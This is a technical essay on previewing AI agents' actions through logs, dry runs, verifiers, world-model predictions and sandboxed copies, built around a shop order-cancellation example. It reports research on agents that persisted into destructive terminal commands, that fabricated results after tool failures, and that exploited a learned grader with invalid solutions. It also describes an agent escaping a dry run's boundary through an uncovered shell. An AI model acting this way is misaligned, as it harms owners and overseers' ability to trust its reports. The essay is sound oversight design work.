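A log entry records the action the agent requested, $a_t$, but not its effect. The effect is the difference between the shop's state before the action, $s_t$, and its state afterwards, $T(s_t, a_t)$, so it also depends on the starting state and the shop's code. For example, if an entry records a request to cancel order 1042 with the refund option set to false, a reviewer would have to know from the documentation that Shopify's call would still void an authorised payment.

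The form of the entry determines how much a reviewer can judge:

| Log entry | What a reviewer can judge | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| `click(512, 388)` | Almost nothing without the screenshot that the agent saw | Which button it was, on which order |
| Click on "Cancel" on the page of order 1042 | Whether the agent chose the right order and operation | The dialog that follows and its ticked box |
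| `UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE customer_id = 88` | The table, the new value and the rule for selecting rows | How many orders match, and what other code does in response |
| The full diff of a pull request | Every line that would change | Whether the new code works, and what happens after a merge |

The database statement could also cancel any other orders that customer 88 placed last year. The reviewer can check for these by running a query that counts the rows matching the same condition. But the reviewer can't tell from the count whether the shop's software reacts to the new status by issuing a refund or sending an email.

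A diff is the most informative of the four because it contains the proposed change itself, but some consequences depend on settings elsewhere. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, an organisation's settings can prevent the workflow from creating the pull request, in which case GitHub by default opens an issue with a link to the branch. By default, merging the pull request also closes any issue that triggered the workflow, and creating it doesn't start the repository's automated tests, so a reviewer can't assume that they have run.

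An executor can make an entry more useful by reading the current state when it records the action. Foreguard does this for file changes by comparing the current file with the text the agent wants to write. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes a chat program that shows each proposed change to its settings with the target and, where available, the old and new values. For a click, the executor could save the latest screenshot and mark where the click would land. The shop's log could show order 1042 changing from "open" to "cancelled", but it would still miss indirect effects such as the email to the customer, which isn't a field in the order.

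### Previews computed by the target system

The system that would carry out the action usually has more of the information needed to predict its effect, and some systems offer their own preview. Terraform, which creates and changes servers and other cloud infrastructure from configuration files, has a plan command that compares the configuration with the current infrastructure and lists what Terraform would create, change or destroy. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, has a server-side dry run. The server checks the request and fills in default values much as it would for a real one, then returns the resulting object without storing it. This can reveal a missing permission or a local rule that forbids the change, neither of which a reviewer could see in a bare log entry.

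These previews are also incomplete. Some values, such as the address of a new server, are set only when Terraform makes the changes, so its plan marks them as unknown. The Kubernetes dry run doesn't store the object, so other parts of the system don't react to it. It can accept a request to run a program whose files don't exist, because that error appears only when a machine tries to download them.

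A plan can also leave out changes. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run* reports that Terraform's plans sometimes omitted changes that provider plugins, its add-ons for particular services, calculated only during the real run, though it cites no bug report for this. It recommends using the same code for the dry run and the real run, with a guard around the lines that write, because two separate versions tend to diverge. It also proposes labeling each preview by how much the tool checked. "Syntax" would mean that the tool checked only the form of the request, and "state" that it also consulted the live system. A separate field would mark effects that the tool can't simulate.

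If the shop's cancellation tool had such a preview, it could return the refund amount and whether the customer would get an email. The shop's software would calculate both from its own rules, so the owner wouldn't need to know about the exception for authorised payments. But the preview wouldn't show whether the payment company would accept the refund, unless that company offered a preview too.

Most shell commands have no preview. For these, *ShellVis* (2026) points to `try`, a Linux program that lets the user inspect a command's effects before changing the live system. The program runs the command in a sandbox, so it is closer to a sandboxed copy than to an action log.

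### Checking an action without running it

Software can catch some mistakes using only the action and a little information about the computer. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this on shell commands and code edits, focusing mainly on silent failures, in which an action takes effect in the wrong place and produces no error. Without an error message to prompt a correction, the agent carries on as if the action had worked.

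Althoubi built a verifier for shell commands. It uses the shell to check that the command is well formed, looks for the program on the computer, and compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. The test set had 9,930 commands for 482 tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a collection of human-written examples. The rest were invalid, divided equally among commands with a nonexistent program, broken syntax, a wrong long option, or a wrong short option.

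The verifier detected 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for syntax errors and missing programs caught every such error with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the options check, because the verifier had failed to extract some real options from the help texts. When Althoubi had it abstain on one ambiguous kind of option, the false-positive rate fell to 7.0%. Detection didn't fall, but the test couldn't have shown a drop because none of the invalid commands contained an error involving that kind of option.

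Four in five commands in the test were invalid, which makes the warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. If 5 in every 100 of an agent's commands were invalid, the verifier would flag about 4.8 of those and 9.5 of the 95 valid ones at the original rates, so about two in three warnings would be false. Althoubi recommends blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and only warning about a suspicious option.

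Althoubi's experiment on code edits compared ways of telling a program where to make a change. It used 640 edits to 224 Python files, some of which were altered after an agent would have read them but before the edit. Some formats quote the code around the change, so the program can search for that code and refuse the edit if it isn't there. With exact matching, these formats never failed silently. When the code had shifted by a single line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unaltered files, because several functions shared a name.

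The matching rule also affects how often edits fail silently. A looser search, which accepts code merely similar to the quotation, failed silently in 2.3% of single edits and in 39% of edits that changed several places at once. Althoubi's own program refuses an edit whenever the match is ambiguous. It failed silently once in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the looser search.

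Like an edit by line number, a click recorded as pixel coordinates can hit the wrong target if the content moves before the owner executes it. If a new order arrives at the top of the shop's list, every other order moves down a row, and `click(512, 388)` lands on a different order without any error. The executor can't detect the mistake because the coordinates don't identify the intended order. An entry that names order 1042 avoids this problem.

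Althoubi acknowledges that the errors in the study were artificial. The only output from a real model was 42 commands and nine edits, all valid, so the study doesn't show how often agents make the mistakes that the verifier catches. More importantly, the verifier checks only whether the computer can carry out an action as written. A well-formed command to cancel order 1041 would pass, even though the duplicate is order 1042.

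Warnings like these can help the agent as well as the reviewer. *StateMirror* (2026) describes a checker that looks for hallucinated tool calls from coding agents before the calls run. Agents repaired 95 of 100 such calls after seeing the checker's warnings but no results from running the calls. The checker also has a report mode, which produces a log similar to a dry run's but is not a dry run, because it lets the actions proceed.

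The owner can also write rules about the task itself. ai-tool-guard can apply rules to a recorded list of calls without executing them, and report which calls the rules would block or send for approval. A rule against cancellations that email the customer would catch both entries in the shop's log if the agent had requested the emails through the tool's notification setting. The same rule would miss both cancellations in a log of clicks, because the ticked box appears in a dialog that the dry run never opened.

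## What the record misses after the first withheld action

An owner can fairly read the first entry in an action log as what the agent would do in a real run. From the second entry on, the agent may be reacting to a stand-in result, so the log can include actions the agent wouldn't take in a real run and omit ones it would.

### The case for reading the log as a preview

The agent chooses each action from what it has seen and done so far. If it sees the same things in the dry run as it would in a real run, it will choose the same actions, and the log will list them. The two runs start from the same state, so the first observation $o_0$ is the same, and so is the first action $a_0$. If $o_1$ is also the same, then so is $a_1$, and so on to the end.

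Models choose actions with some randomness, so a dry run can match the real run only in how likely each action is. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), an experiment with six models on tool-using tasks, found only 63.3% agreement between two runs in which nothing had gone wrong. Even a perfect dry run would therefore show the owner just one of several courses the real run might take.

The bigger problem is the assumption about what the agent sees. When the executor withholds $a_t$, the system stays at $s_t$ instead of moving to $T(s_t, a_t)$. If the executor then shows the agent the actual system, the next observations in the two runs are

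$$o^{\text{real}}_{t+1} = O(T(s_t, a_t)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad o^{\text{dry}}_{t+1} = O(s_t).$$

When a dry run withholds an action, the agent may observe something different from what it would have observed if the action had run. If the two observations look alike, the agent's next choice is unaffected. If they differ, the record can no longer be assumed to show what the agent would have done in a real run. This remains true at later steps, even if later observations match, because the agent's policy $\pi$ depends on the whole history, which now differs between the two runs.

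### The dialog that never opens

Suppose the shop's executor lets the agent open order pages but withholds any click on Cancel. The two runs might then go as follows:

| Step | Real run | Dry run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicks Cancel on order 1042, and the dialog opens | Clicks Cancel on order 1042, and the page stays the same |
| 2 | Leaves the box ticked and clicks Confirm | Clicks Cancel again |
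| 3 | Opens order 1058 | Gives up on 1042 and opens order 1058 |
| 4 | Clicks Cancel, and the dialog opens | Clicks Cancel, and the page stays the same |
| 5 | Leaves the box ticked and clicks Confirm | Reports that the Cancel button doesn't work |

The right-hand column shows only one plausible course, but any other would have the same gap. The log accurately lists every click the executor withheld, but it omits the ticked box because the agent never reached the dialog and so never had to decide about the emails. The owner sees Cancel clicks on the correct orders, 1042 and 1058, and may well approve the run. The real run then emails both customers.

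The log can also make the agent look worse than it is. The repeated click in step 2 looks like a fault, but the agent clicked again only because the executor had withheld the first click.

If the executor withholds every click, the dry run diverges from a real run even earlier, when the agent tries to open order 1042. The log is more complete for an agent that uses tool calls, because its cancellation call includes the notification setting. But the log still omits whatever the agent would do after the shop's response, for example if the shop refused to cancel an order that had already shipped.

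### How quickly the log can go wrong

Later entries are less likely to be on the real path. Suppose that each withheld action has probability $q$ of leaving the agent's next decision the same as in a real run, independently of the other withheld actions. The first entry is always on the real path. The $n$th entry is still on it only if none of the $n-1$ withheld actions before it changed a decision, which has probability $q^{n-1}$. If $q$ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the fifth entry is on the real path with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%.

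| $q$ | Second entry | Fifth entry | Tenth entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 66% | 39% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 96% | 91% |

The independence assumption is doubtful, because some tasks hardly depend on the results of earlier actions and others depend on them at every step. Suppose that in half of an owner's tasks no withheld action changes a decision, and that in the other half the first one does. Then the second and fifth entries are each on the real path half the time. With independence and $q = 0.5$, the second entry would also be on the real path half the time, but the fifth would be on it only 6% of the time.

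An entry can also match the real run after the agent has left the real path. In the table of clicks above, the agent still goes on to order 1058 because it found that order before the executor withheld anything. So the 6% is the chance that the agent reached the fifth entry without a withheld action changing its decisions, not the share of entries that are correct.

The exponent is the number of stand-in results the agent has seen, which may be smaller than the number of earlier entries. For example, if the agent requests both cancellations in a single turn, it has chosen the second before seeing any response to the first.

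### When the log stays accurate

This problem doesn't affect a log whose only write comes at the end. If the agent reads the order list, compares the orders and finishes with one cancellation call, the stand-in result comes too late to distort any decision.

Several writes are also fine if the agent bases all of them on what it read beforehand. The two cancellation calls are an example, since cancelling 1042 doesn't affect whether 1058 is a duplicate. But if the agent lists the orders again after each cancellation to check its work, it will find 1042 still open and may react to that.

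GitHub's staged mode avoids the problem even for long runs, because the agent sees what it would see in a live run, except for changes other people make in the meantime.

An owner can reduce what the record misses by telling the agent to finish all its reading first and then request every change together. That works for tool calls, but not for a screen agent that has to click Cancel before it can see the dialog. An owner who already has a log can check at each entry whether the real system would have returned anything the agent needed for its next decision. If so, the entries after it are guesses about the real run.

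### What the executor can return instead

The executor has to return something after it withholds an action, and its choice affects what the agent does next.

| Stand-in result | What the agent receives after clicking Cancel | What it may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged screen | The real order page, with no dialog | Click again or look for another way to cancel |
| False report of success | A message that the click or cancellation succeeded | Move on, then find the order still open |
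| Notice | A message that nothing was executed | Guess what the dialog contains, or stop |
| Predicted outcome | A generated picture or description of the dialog | Carry on with whatever dialog the predictor produced |

### The unchanged screen

An accurate screenshot doesn't explain why the click had no effect. The agent may conclude that it missed the button, that the page is slow or that the button is broken. The first two explanations give it a reason to try again. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes loops in which agents keep choosing actions that leave the interface unchanged, and calls this a common planning failure.

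An agent might also try a different route. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for this. It introduces BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 desktop tasks that test whether agents pursue a goal regardless of whether it is safe, sensible or possible. Thirty of the tasks have contradictory or infeasible goals, such as creating a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a disk too small to hold it. When agents failed at this through the graphical interface, they turned to powerful terminal commands, which sometimes damaged the partition table so badly that the virtual machine could no longer start. In another task, agents scrolled endlessly through YouTube for a video supposedly uploaded 46 years ago.

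Across nine models, agents showed this kind of blind persistence in 80.8% of tasks and in 87.4% of those with contradictory or infeasible goals. A language model judged the runs and agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time. Prompting the agent to consider the context lowered the overall rate to 65.2%, and prompting it to reflect before acting lowered the rate to 61.4%.

These rates don't carry over to dry runs. Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The goals were also impossible or contradictory from the start, whereas cancelling a duplicate order is a reasonable request that only the executor blocks. An agent whose clicks do nothing may give up sooner than one in BLIND-ACT, or persist longer because the task looks easy.

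Still, the partition example shows that an unchanged screen can cause unsafe actions as well as misleading entries. Suppose the executor withholds clicks, but the agent also has a shell that the dry run doesn't cover. If the Cancel button seems broken, the agent has a reason to use the shell. It could then cancel order 1042 for real, by a route it might never have tried if the button had worked.

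### A false report of success

A reply of "success" works well for the two cancellation calls, because the agent keeps going and the log is correct. Problems arise when the agent reads data that the withheld action should have changed. It has been told that order 1042 is cancelled, but the order list still shows it as open. The agent might cancel the order again, report an error, or assume that the shop is slow, which would be reasonable because Shopify handles cancellations as background jobs.

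*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term "silent API failure" for a response that looks successful but doesn't answer the request. A false report of success fits that description, except that the executor produces it on purpose.

Agents are much worse at noticing wrong values than at noticing reported errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* planted faults in tool results across 1,920 trials. Agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported nonexistent problems in 26.8% of trials, so the 58.8% overstates how often they detected the wrong value. A prompt asking for a check after each call did not close the gap.

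*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that after a fault, agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs. In 6% to 26% of runs, the agent ended by confidently stating a result it had never obtained. These false claims usually began when the agent accepted bad data the first time it saw it, before any retry.

Both experiments tampered with the results of tools, whereas a recording dry run returns real results for reads and false ones only for writes. The same weakness could still affect the log whenever a write should return data. Suppose the agent tries to add a note to order 1042 with the refund's reference number. If the dry run returned only "success" for the refund, the agent may invent a number, and the logged note will differ from the one the real run would have produced. If the executor makes up the number instead, the note looks complete, and the owner can't easily tell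 that the number is false.

### A notice that nothing was executed

An executor can avoid these false beliefs by telling the agent what happened. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a tool's failure honestly when they were told about it. When they had to infer the failure, they stated a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. How often agents fabricated depended almost entirely on whether the response envelope, the structured part around the content, signalled the failure.

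Architect pairs its dry-run notice with the status "success", so a model that sees both gets conflicting information. This is a reason to put the notice in the status field as well as the text.

A notice also leaves the agent without the information the action would have produced. According to Architect's documentation, the model "continues planning with the information it has". Architect's reading tools still run on the real files, so an agent that has "written" a new test file won't find it when it tries to open it, and one that has "edited" a function will still see the old version. The agent has to remember its own pending changes, which accumulate as the run goes on.

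In the shop, the agent would learn that the executor had withheld its click on Cancel, but it wouldn't see the dialog that the click would have opened. It might correctly expect a confirmation step and report that it would click Confirm, but it would have no reason to mention a ticked box it had never seen.

The agent can at least report that uncertainty. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* attached warnings to suspect tool results and found that agents still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of cases. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, although the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. The prompt made no difference when the agent had no evidence that something was wrong. The experiment tested question answering, so its numbers may not apply to planning. But it suggests combining the notice with permission to stop. The log could then end with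 "the next step depends on what appears after Cancel" instead of a confident guess.

The notice has another cost, because an agent that knows nothing is at stake may behave differently from one that believes its actions count.

### Predicting the result

The executor could instead give the agent a prediction of what the real system would have returned. Simple rules may be enough for a few well-understood actions. For example, after withholding the cancellation of order 1042, the executor could change that order's status to "cancelled" in every later list it passes to the agent. Those lists would then agree with the report of success, but somebody would have to write a rule for every kind of change.

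A language model can make predictions without such rules. In ToolEmu, an early example from 2023, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate tools so that they could look for risky behaviour in agents without building the tools or letting the agents do damage. More recent systems learn from recordings of real software. Researchers use the term "world model" for a model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action.

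### Predicting the output of commands

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents. Running a project's code normally requires a container with all the software the project depends on, and setting up thousands of containers takes a lot of resources. SWE-World actually carries out the actions that need few resources, such as listing, reading and editing files. When the agent runs a program or a test, a language model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code, which indicates whether the command succeeded. A separate model predicts the outcome of the final tests. Both models learned from records of agents working in real containers.

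Sun and colleagues tested predicted command output on 500 issues from 12 Python projects. They gave the same agent either real or predicted output while it worked, then ran the real tests on the code it submitted. The agent resolved 68.4% of the issues with real output and 60.2% with output from the best predictor, a net loss of 41 issues. With output from GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model, it resolved 59.4%, so the best predictor's special training added little.

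The model that predicts the final tests was right 77% of the time, and 22% of the solutions it passed had actually failed. Such errors can become more common when an agent learns to exploit them. In a training run with a weaker version of this model, the agent began to submit short, invalid solutions that the model accepted.

Losing only 8.2 percentage points over whole runs is a good result, but the predictors had help that a dry run couldn't provide. They received the agent's code and also the correct solution to the issue, which the researchers hid from the agent. In the shop, this would be like giving the predictor the correct list of orders to cancel. The test also measured only whether the final code worked. An agent could take quite different steps with predicted output and still fix the bug, but an owner reading an action log needs the steps to match those of a real run.

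### Predicting the next screen

Guan and colleagues built a system that predicts the next screen in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Given a screenshot and an action, one model briefly describes what will change, such as a dialog opening, and another edits the screenshot to match. They trained the system on 2,876 recorded steps and tested it on 339 others.

A dry run raises the question of whether an agent would choose the same next action from a predicted screen as from the real one. One measure comes close to testing this. An agent chose an action once from a real screenshot with an accurate description, and once from the predicted description alone. The score compared the two choices, with a quarter of the weight on the type of action, a quarter on whether the agent considered the task finished, and half on details such as which button it clicked. The best version scored 0.56 with GPT-4.1-mini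 and 0.47 with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Those scores are low for a single step, but the agent had no screenshot in the second condition, so the scores reflect both wrong predictions and the missing screenshot. They are averages of partial matches, so they can't replace $q$ in the earlier calculation. The agents are also old models, and a newer one might make better use of the descriptions.

The text in the predicted pictures also differed from the text on the real screens, with an average similarity of 0.716, where 1 is a perfect match. That may be good enough to show that a dialog has opened, but in the duplicate-order task the agent depends on small details such as an order number or whether a box is ticked.

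The training data probably matters too. Guan and colleagues used only steps from successful runs and removed those that left the screen unchanged. A predictor trained on few failed actions may show a dialog opening when the real button would have done nothing.

### Predicting whether an action is safe

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction to stop dangerous actions on phones. It first screens the user's request. Then, before each action, a model describes in words what the next screen will be and labels the action safe or unsafe. If the action is labeled safe, it runs and the agent sees the real result. SeerGuard therefore guards live runs, but a dry run could use the same kind of prediction in place of a real result.

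Yu and colleagues' model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about what the next screen would contain, up from 70.2% for the model they started from. People who saw the current screen and were told the next action scored 83.2%, so even they were wrong about one time in six.

The researchers also tested the safety labels on 204 recorded phone tasks, half of them unsafe. The model correctly flagged about 81 of the 102 unsafe tasks but also wrongly flagged about 41 of the 102 safe ones. It was judging complete recordings, which is easier than predicting the consequences of an action that hasn't happened yet.

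The last test used 250 phone tasks, 150 of them high-risk. Yu and colleagues calculated a risk-cost score that gave 80% of the weight to high-risk tasks the agent completed and 20% to low-risk tasks it refused. SeerGuard lowered the score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent based on the small model Qwen3-VL-8B. The published scores imply that, with SeerGuard, the agent completed about 13% of high-risk tasks, down from about 43%, and refused about 17% of low-risk tasks, up from almost none.

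Better prediction explains only part of that improvement. When the researchers replaced their specially trained model with the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B, the score still fell to 0.170. Most of the benefit seems to come from having any model check each action before it runs.

### Recorded steps and live success

Guan and colleagues also used their predictions to help agents choose between possible actions. The agent proposed five actions, the system predicted a screen for each, and the agent picked one. The test scored single steps, and no agent completed a task in it. Its "task score" is the share of steps in which the agent picked the action in the recording. With GPT-4o, this score rose from 45.6% to 47.2%, and the largest gain among the four agents was about three percentage points.

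Scoring an agent by how closely it matches a recording can underrate it, because most tasks can be done in more than one way. If the recording shows order 1042 being opened from the list and the agent finds it through the search box, the agent's step counts as wrong.

Testing an agent on recorded successful runs can overstate its reliability, because every step starts from a screen that the successful run reached. An agent that makes a mistake at step 3 still gets the correct screen at step 4, whereas in a live run it would have to continue from its mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task, it completes a ten-step task with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

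Predicted stand-in results raise the same difficulty, because each prediction becomes part of the history for the next one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models, distinguishes models that predict a single step from simulators that can chain many steps while obeying the rules of the environment. A dry run with several withheld actions needs a simulator. If the executor predicts a dialog and the agent clicks Confirm in it, the executor then has to predict the effect of a click in a dialog that never existed. If each prediction has a 90% chance of being good enough, ten in a row are all good enough about 35% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require about 99% at each step.

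SeerGuard doesn't have this problem because the agent sees the real screen after every action. SWE-World reduces it by keeping the files real, so a wrong prediction about a program's output doesn't change the code the agent reads next.

The calculation is too pessimistic where the agent can recover. Sun and colleagues argue that small errors in predicted output are often harmless, because the agent can keep exploring and correct itself. That makes sense for an error message with slightly wrong wording, but it doesn't help with the dialog, because an agent that sees an unticked box has no reason to correct anything.

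### Facts that only the real system holds

Better training can't remove every error, because the result of an action can depend on parts of the state that the predictor has never seen. Suppose two shops have identical order pages. In shop A, the box in the dialog is ticked by default, but the owner of shop B has changed that setting. Write $s_A$ and $s_B$ for their states and $a$ for the click on Cancel. Then

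$$O(s_A) = O(s_B) \qquad \text{but} \qquad O(T(s_A, a)) \neq O(T(s_B, a)).$$

If everything the agent has seen is the same in two shops, the predictor receives the same input from both, so it must give the same prediction for each, or the same odds of different predictions. If half of all such shops have ticked a box the agent hasn't seen, no predictor can be right about that box more than half the time on average.

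A colleague may have cancelled order 1042 a minute ago, or the warehouse may already have packed it. The payment company may refuse the refund. If it accepts, it will issue a reference number that doesn't exist yet. A predictor can produce a plausible version of any of these details, and the agent will probably treat it as real.

The executor can look up some of these facts before it predicts. If the shop has a settings page that lists the default for customer emails, the executor can read that page to answer the question about the box. Sun and colleagues kept file operations real for a similar reason, since a language model might invent files or their contents and badly mislead the agent. But the executor can't look up whether the payment company would accept the refund.

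*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), another survey, describes world modelling as "not a stand-in for reality" and warns that confidently wrong predictions can be worse than none. The shop's dialog could easily produce such a case. If the executor withholds the click on Cancel and predicts nothing, the log ends at that click, and a careful owner may wonder what comes next. If it wrongly predicts a dialog with the box unticked, the agent clicks Confirm, and the log shows a complete cancellation with no email to the customer. The owner then has a specific reason to believe the real run won't send one.

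## Running the agent in a sandboxed copy

In a sandboxed copy of the shop, the click on Cancel really runs, so nobody has to predict what follows. The dialog opens with its box ticked, the agent has to decide whether to leave it ticked, and the order list then shows order 1042 as cancelled. If the agent cancels 1041 by mistake, the next screen shows that order as cancelled instead, and the owner can see whether the agent notices.

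In the other two designs, the dry run is harmless because the executor doesn't carry out the agent's changes. In a copy, the executor carries out all of them, so safety depends on a boundary around the copy. Write $s'_t$ for the state of the copy, as before, and $w_t$ for everything outside it, including the real shop, the payment company and the customers' inboxes. The boundary holds if every action $a$ that the agent could take leaves $w_t$ as it was:

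$$(s'_t, w_t) \;\xrightarrow{\;a\;}\; (s'_{t+1}, w_t).$$

This condition covers anything the agent might click, type or run, whereas the corresponding condition for screenshots covered only a handful of capture actions. A developer can't check every possible action, so they have to check the ways an action could affect anything outside the copy.

### Isolation and duplication

A dry run in a sandboxed copy needs both isolation and duplication. Isolation restricts what the agent's programs can reach. A container, for example, gives a group of programs its own view of a computer's files, processes and network. Duplication gives the agent a copy of the system it works on.

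The agent described earlier runs inside a sandbox but works on the live shop, so it is isolated but has no copy to work on. It is just as easy to give an agent a copy without isolating it. Suppose the owner installs a test copy of the shop on an ordinary server where a configuration file still holds the live shop's access key. The agent has a copy to work on, but nothing stops it from using the key to reach the live shop.

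A password or access token works from anywhere that can reach the service, including from inside a container. The owner therefore has to know which credentials the agent could find, what each one permits, and which addresses the copy can connect to.

### Copy-on-write

Copying a whole system for every dry run can be slow and take a lot of storage. Copy-on-write avoids most of this copying. The copy and the original share stored data, and the system makes a separate copy of a piece of data only when one side changes it.

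Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, apply this to an agent's files. To fork a folder, their program, BranchFS, creates a branch, which looks like a full copy of the folder but starts as an empty layer on top of it. When the agent changes a file, BranchFS copies that file into the layer and directs later reads and writes to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, BranchFS puts a marker in the layer so that the original doesn't reappear. At the end, either a commit applies the layer's changes to the original folder or an abort discards the layer.

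Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the folder held 100 files or 10,000. A commit took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB, and an abort took at most 0.9 milliseconds. These are medians of ten trials on one machine, but even much longer times would hardly matter next to the seconds a model can take to choose an action.

Wang and Zheng designed branches for agents that try several solutions in parallel and keep the first one that works. A dry run needs only one branch, which the owner can inspect before deciding whether to commit it. But BranchFS makes the original read-only while branches exist, so that a commit can't conflict with newer changes. A shop has to keep taking orders during a dry run, so it needs another way to apply the copy's changes to the live shop.

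### Copying running programs

BranchFS copies files but not the memory of running programs. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would manage the programs in each branch and optionally branch their memory, but haven't built it yet. Leaving memory out causes problems when someone wants to go back to an earlier point. Suppose the shop's software keeps the order list in memory for speed. If the owner restores only the files, the database shows order 1042 as open while the software still displays it as cancelled.

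*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves and restores the files and the running process together. A checkpoint freezes the current layer of changed files and puts an empty layer on top. At the same time, DeltaBox forks the running process and freezes the new copy, which shares the original's memory until either process writes to it. To roll back, DeltaBox switches to the old layers and forks the frozen process again. These operations take few resources because little changes from one step to the next. In the recorded runs, an average step altered about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files.

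Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on software-repair tasks in which the agent returned to earlier states about 28 times per task. On average, a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds and a rollback took 1.86 milliseconds. The checkpoints ran entirely while the agent was waiting for the model's reply. On the same tasks, two sandboxes that save whole virtual machines needed about a second per checkpoint and half a second per rollback.

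DeltaBox has an option to save memory by skipping the full checkpoint after a command it classifies as read-only. This requires telling reads from writes, as a recording executor must, but mistakes do less harm. DeltaBox still preserves any changed files, so a write misclassified as a read isn't lost. In a recording dry run, the same mistake would change the live system.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forks an entire running container, including all its processes, memory, files and internal network connections. DeltaBox needs an extra module in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. TimeTravelContainer instead builds on gVisor, a Google program that reproduces the kernel's functions in an ordinary process, so users don't need administrator rights.

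Guo and colleagues tested container forking on chip-design software that takes a long time to load. Saving a session to disk and opening it in a second copy of the program took 86.5 seconds, while forking the container took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, the times were 185.7 and 3.01 seconds. Their abstract reports memory savings of 31% to 72%, but in their results the saving fell to 24% when two copies of the larger design had each done some work. All the tests replayed fixed commands without a model, so they measure forking but not how well an agent uses it.

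| System | What it copies | Time to make a branch or checkpoint | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| BranchFS | Changed files | About 0.3 ms | 0.3 to 0.9 ms to discard a branch |
| DeltaBox | Changed files and process memory | 10.83 ms, during the wait for the model | 1.86 ms |
| TimeTravelContainer | A whole container, including its internal network | 1.03 s and 3.01 s for two designs | Not measured separately |

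The times aren't directly comparable because the three systems copy different things and ran different tasks on different machines. None of the tests involved a web shop. An owner who runs the shop's software on their own server could presumably fork it with its database. A shop on a hosted platform such as Shopify runs on the platform's computers, so its owner depends on whatever test store the platform provides.

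Unlike the other two designs, rollback lets the owner repeat a single decision to see how the model's choices vary from run to run. The owner can save a checkpoint when the dialog opens, let the agent continue, roll back, and repeat this 20 times. If the agent leaves the box ticked in 12 of the 20 runs, the owner learns far more than from a single run in which it happened to untick the box. The repeats are fair only if the agent's own history is rolled back too. DeltaBox does this for an agent whose process runs inside the sandbox, so the agent resumes exactly where it was at the checkpoint. If the agent runs outside the sandbox, the developer has to cut its history back to the same point.

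### What a rollback leaves in place

A rollback restores the copy but nothing beyond it. Dong and colleagues state this plainly about their own system. It keeps the network connection working across a rollback but "undoes nothing remotely". In the notation above, if the boundary leaks during a run of $k$ steps and the owner then returns to the start, the result is

$$(s'_0, w_k) \qquad \text{and not} \qquad (s'_0, w_0).$$

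After the rollback, the copy again shows order 1042 as open, but the customer still has the email. The rollback can also hide the leak, because it removes the copy's record of sending the email. An owner should therefore keep the logs of a run somewhere the rollback doesn't affect.

Even inside the virtual machine, DeltaBox checkpoints only the files in the agent's working folder. Branches share all other files, which DeltaBox leaves as they are. A shop that keeps its database in another folder would need a different setup.

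Dong and colleagues list three remedies for remote changes such as database writes, all of which need help from outside the sandbox. The remote service can offer transactions, which keep a change provisional until somebody confirms it. The system can defer outputs, holding each message until the run ends. Or a later action can compensate for the first one. In the shop, compensating for a refund would mean charging the customer again, and both transactions would appear on their statement.

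Wang and Zheng propose a form of the second remedy, "effect gating", but leave it as future work. A gateway would store the agent's outside actions, release them on commit and delete them on abort. Effect gating should suit the cancellation email well, since the shop doesn't wait for an answer to it. A refund is harder because the shop needs a response from the payment company before it can mark the refund as complete, so a gateway that holds back the request has to make one up. That brings back the stand-in results of the recording design, although for far fewer actions.

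### Substitutes for the refund and the email

A copy of the shop can't include the payment company or the customers' inboxes, so it needs substitutes for them. The owner can replace the live payment service with its test version, if it has one, or with a small program that answers refund requests in the same format. The real mail server can be replaced with one that accepts and stores every message without delivering it.

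With both in place, the agent can complete the task. It clicks Cancel, which runs the real dialog code, then leaves the box ticked and clicks Confirm. The shop marks order 1042 as cancelled, raises the stock count and requests a refund, which the substitute approves. The email arrives in the test mailbox, where the owner can see which customer would have received it and read its text, which even a complete log of tool calls wouldn't contain.

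The substitutes have less to imitate than a recording executor does, because the shop's own code responds to the agent. They only have to answer the shop's messages to the payment company and the mail server, and both kinds of message have documented formats.

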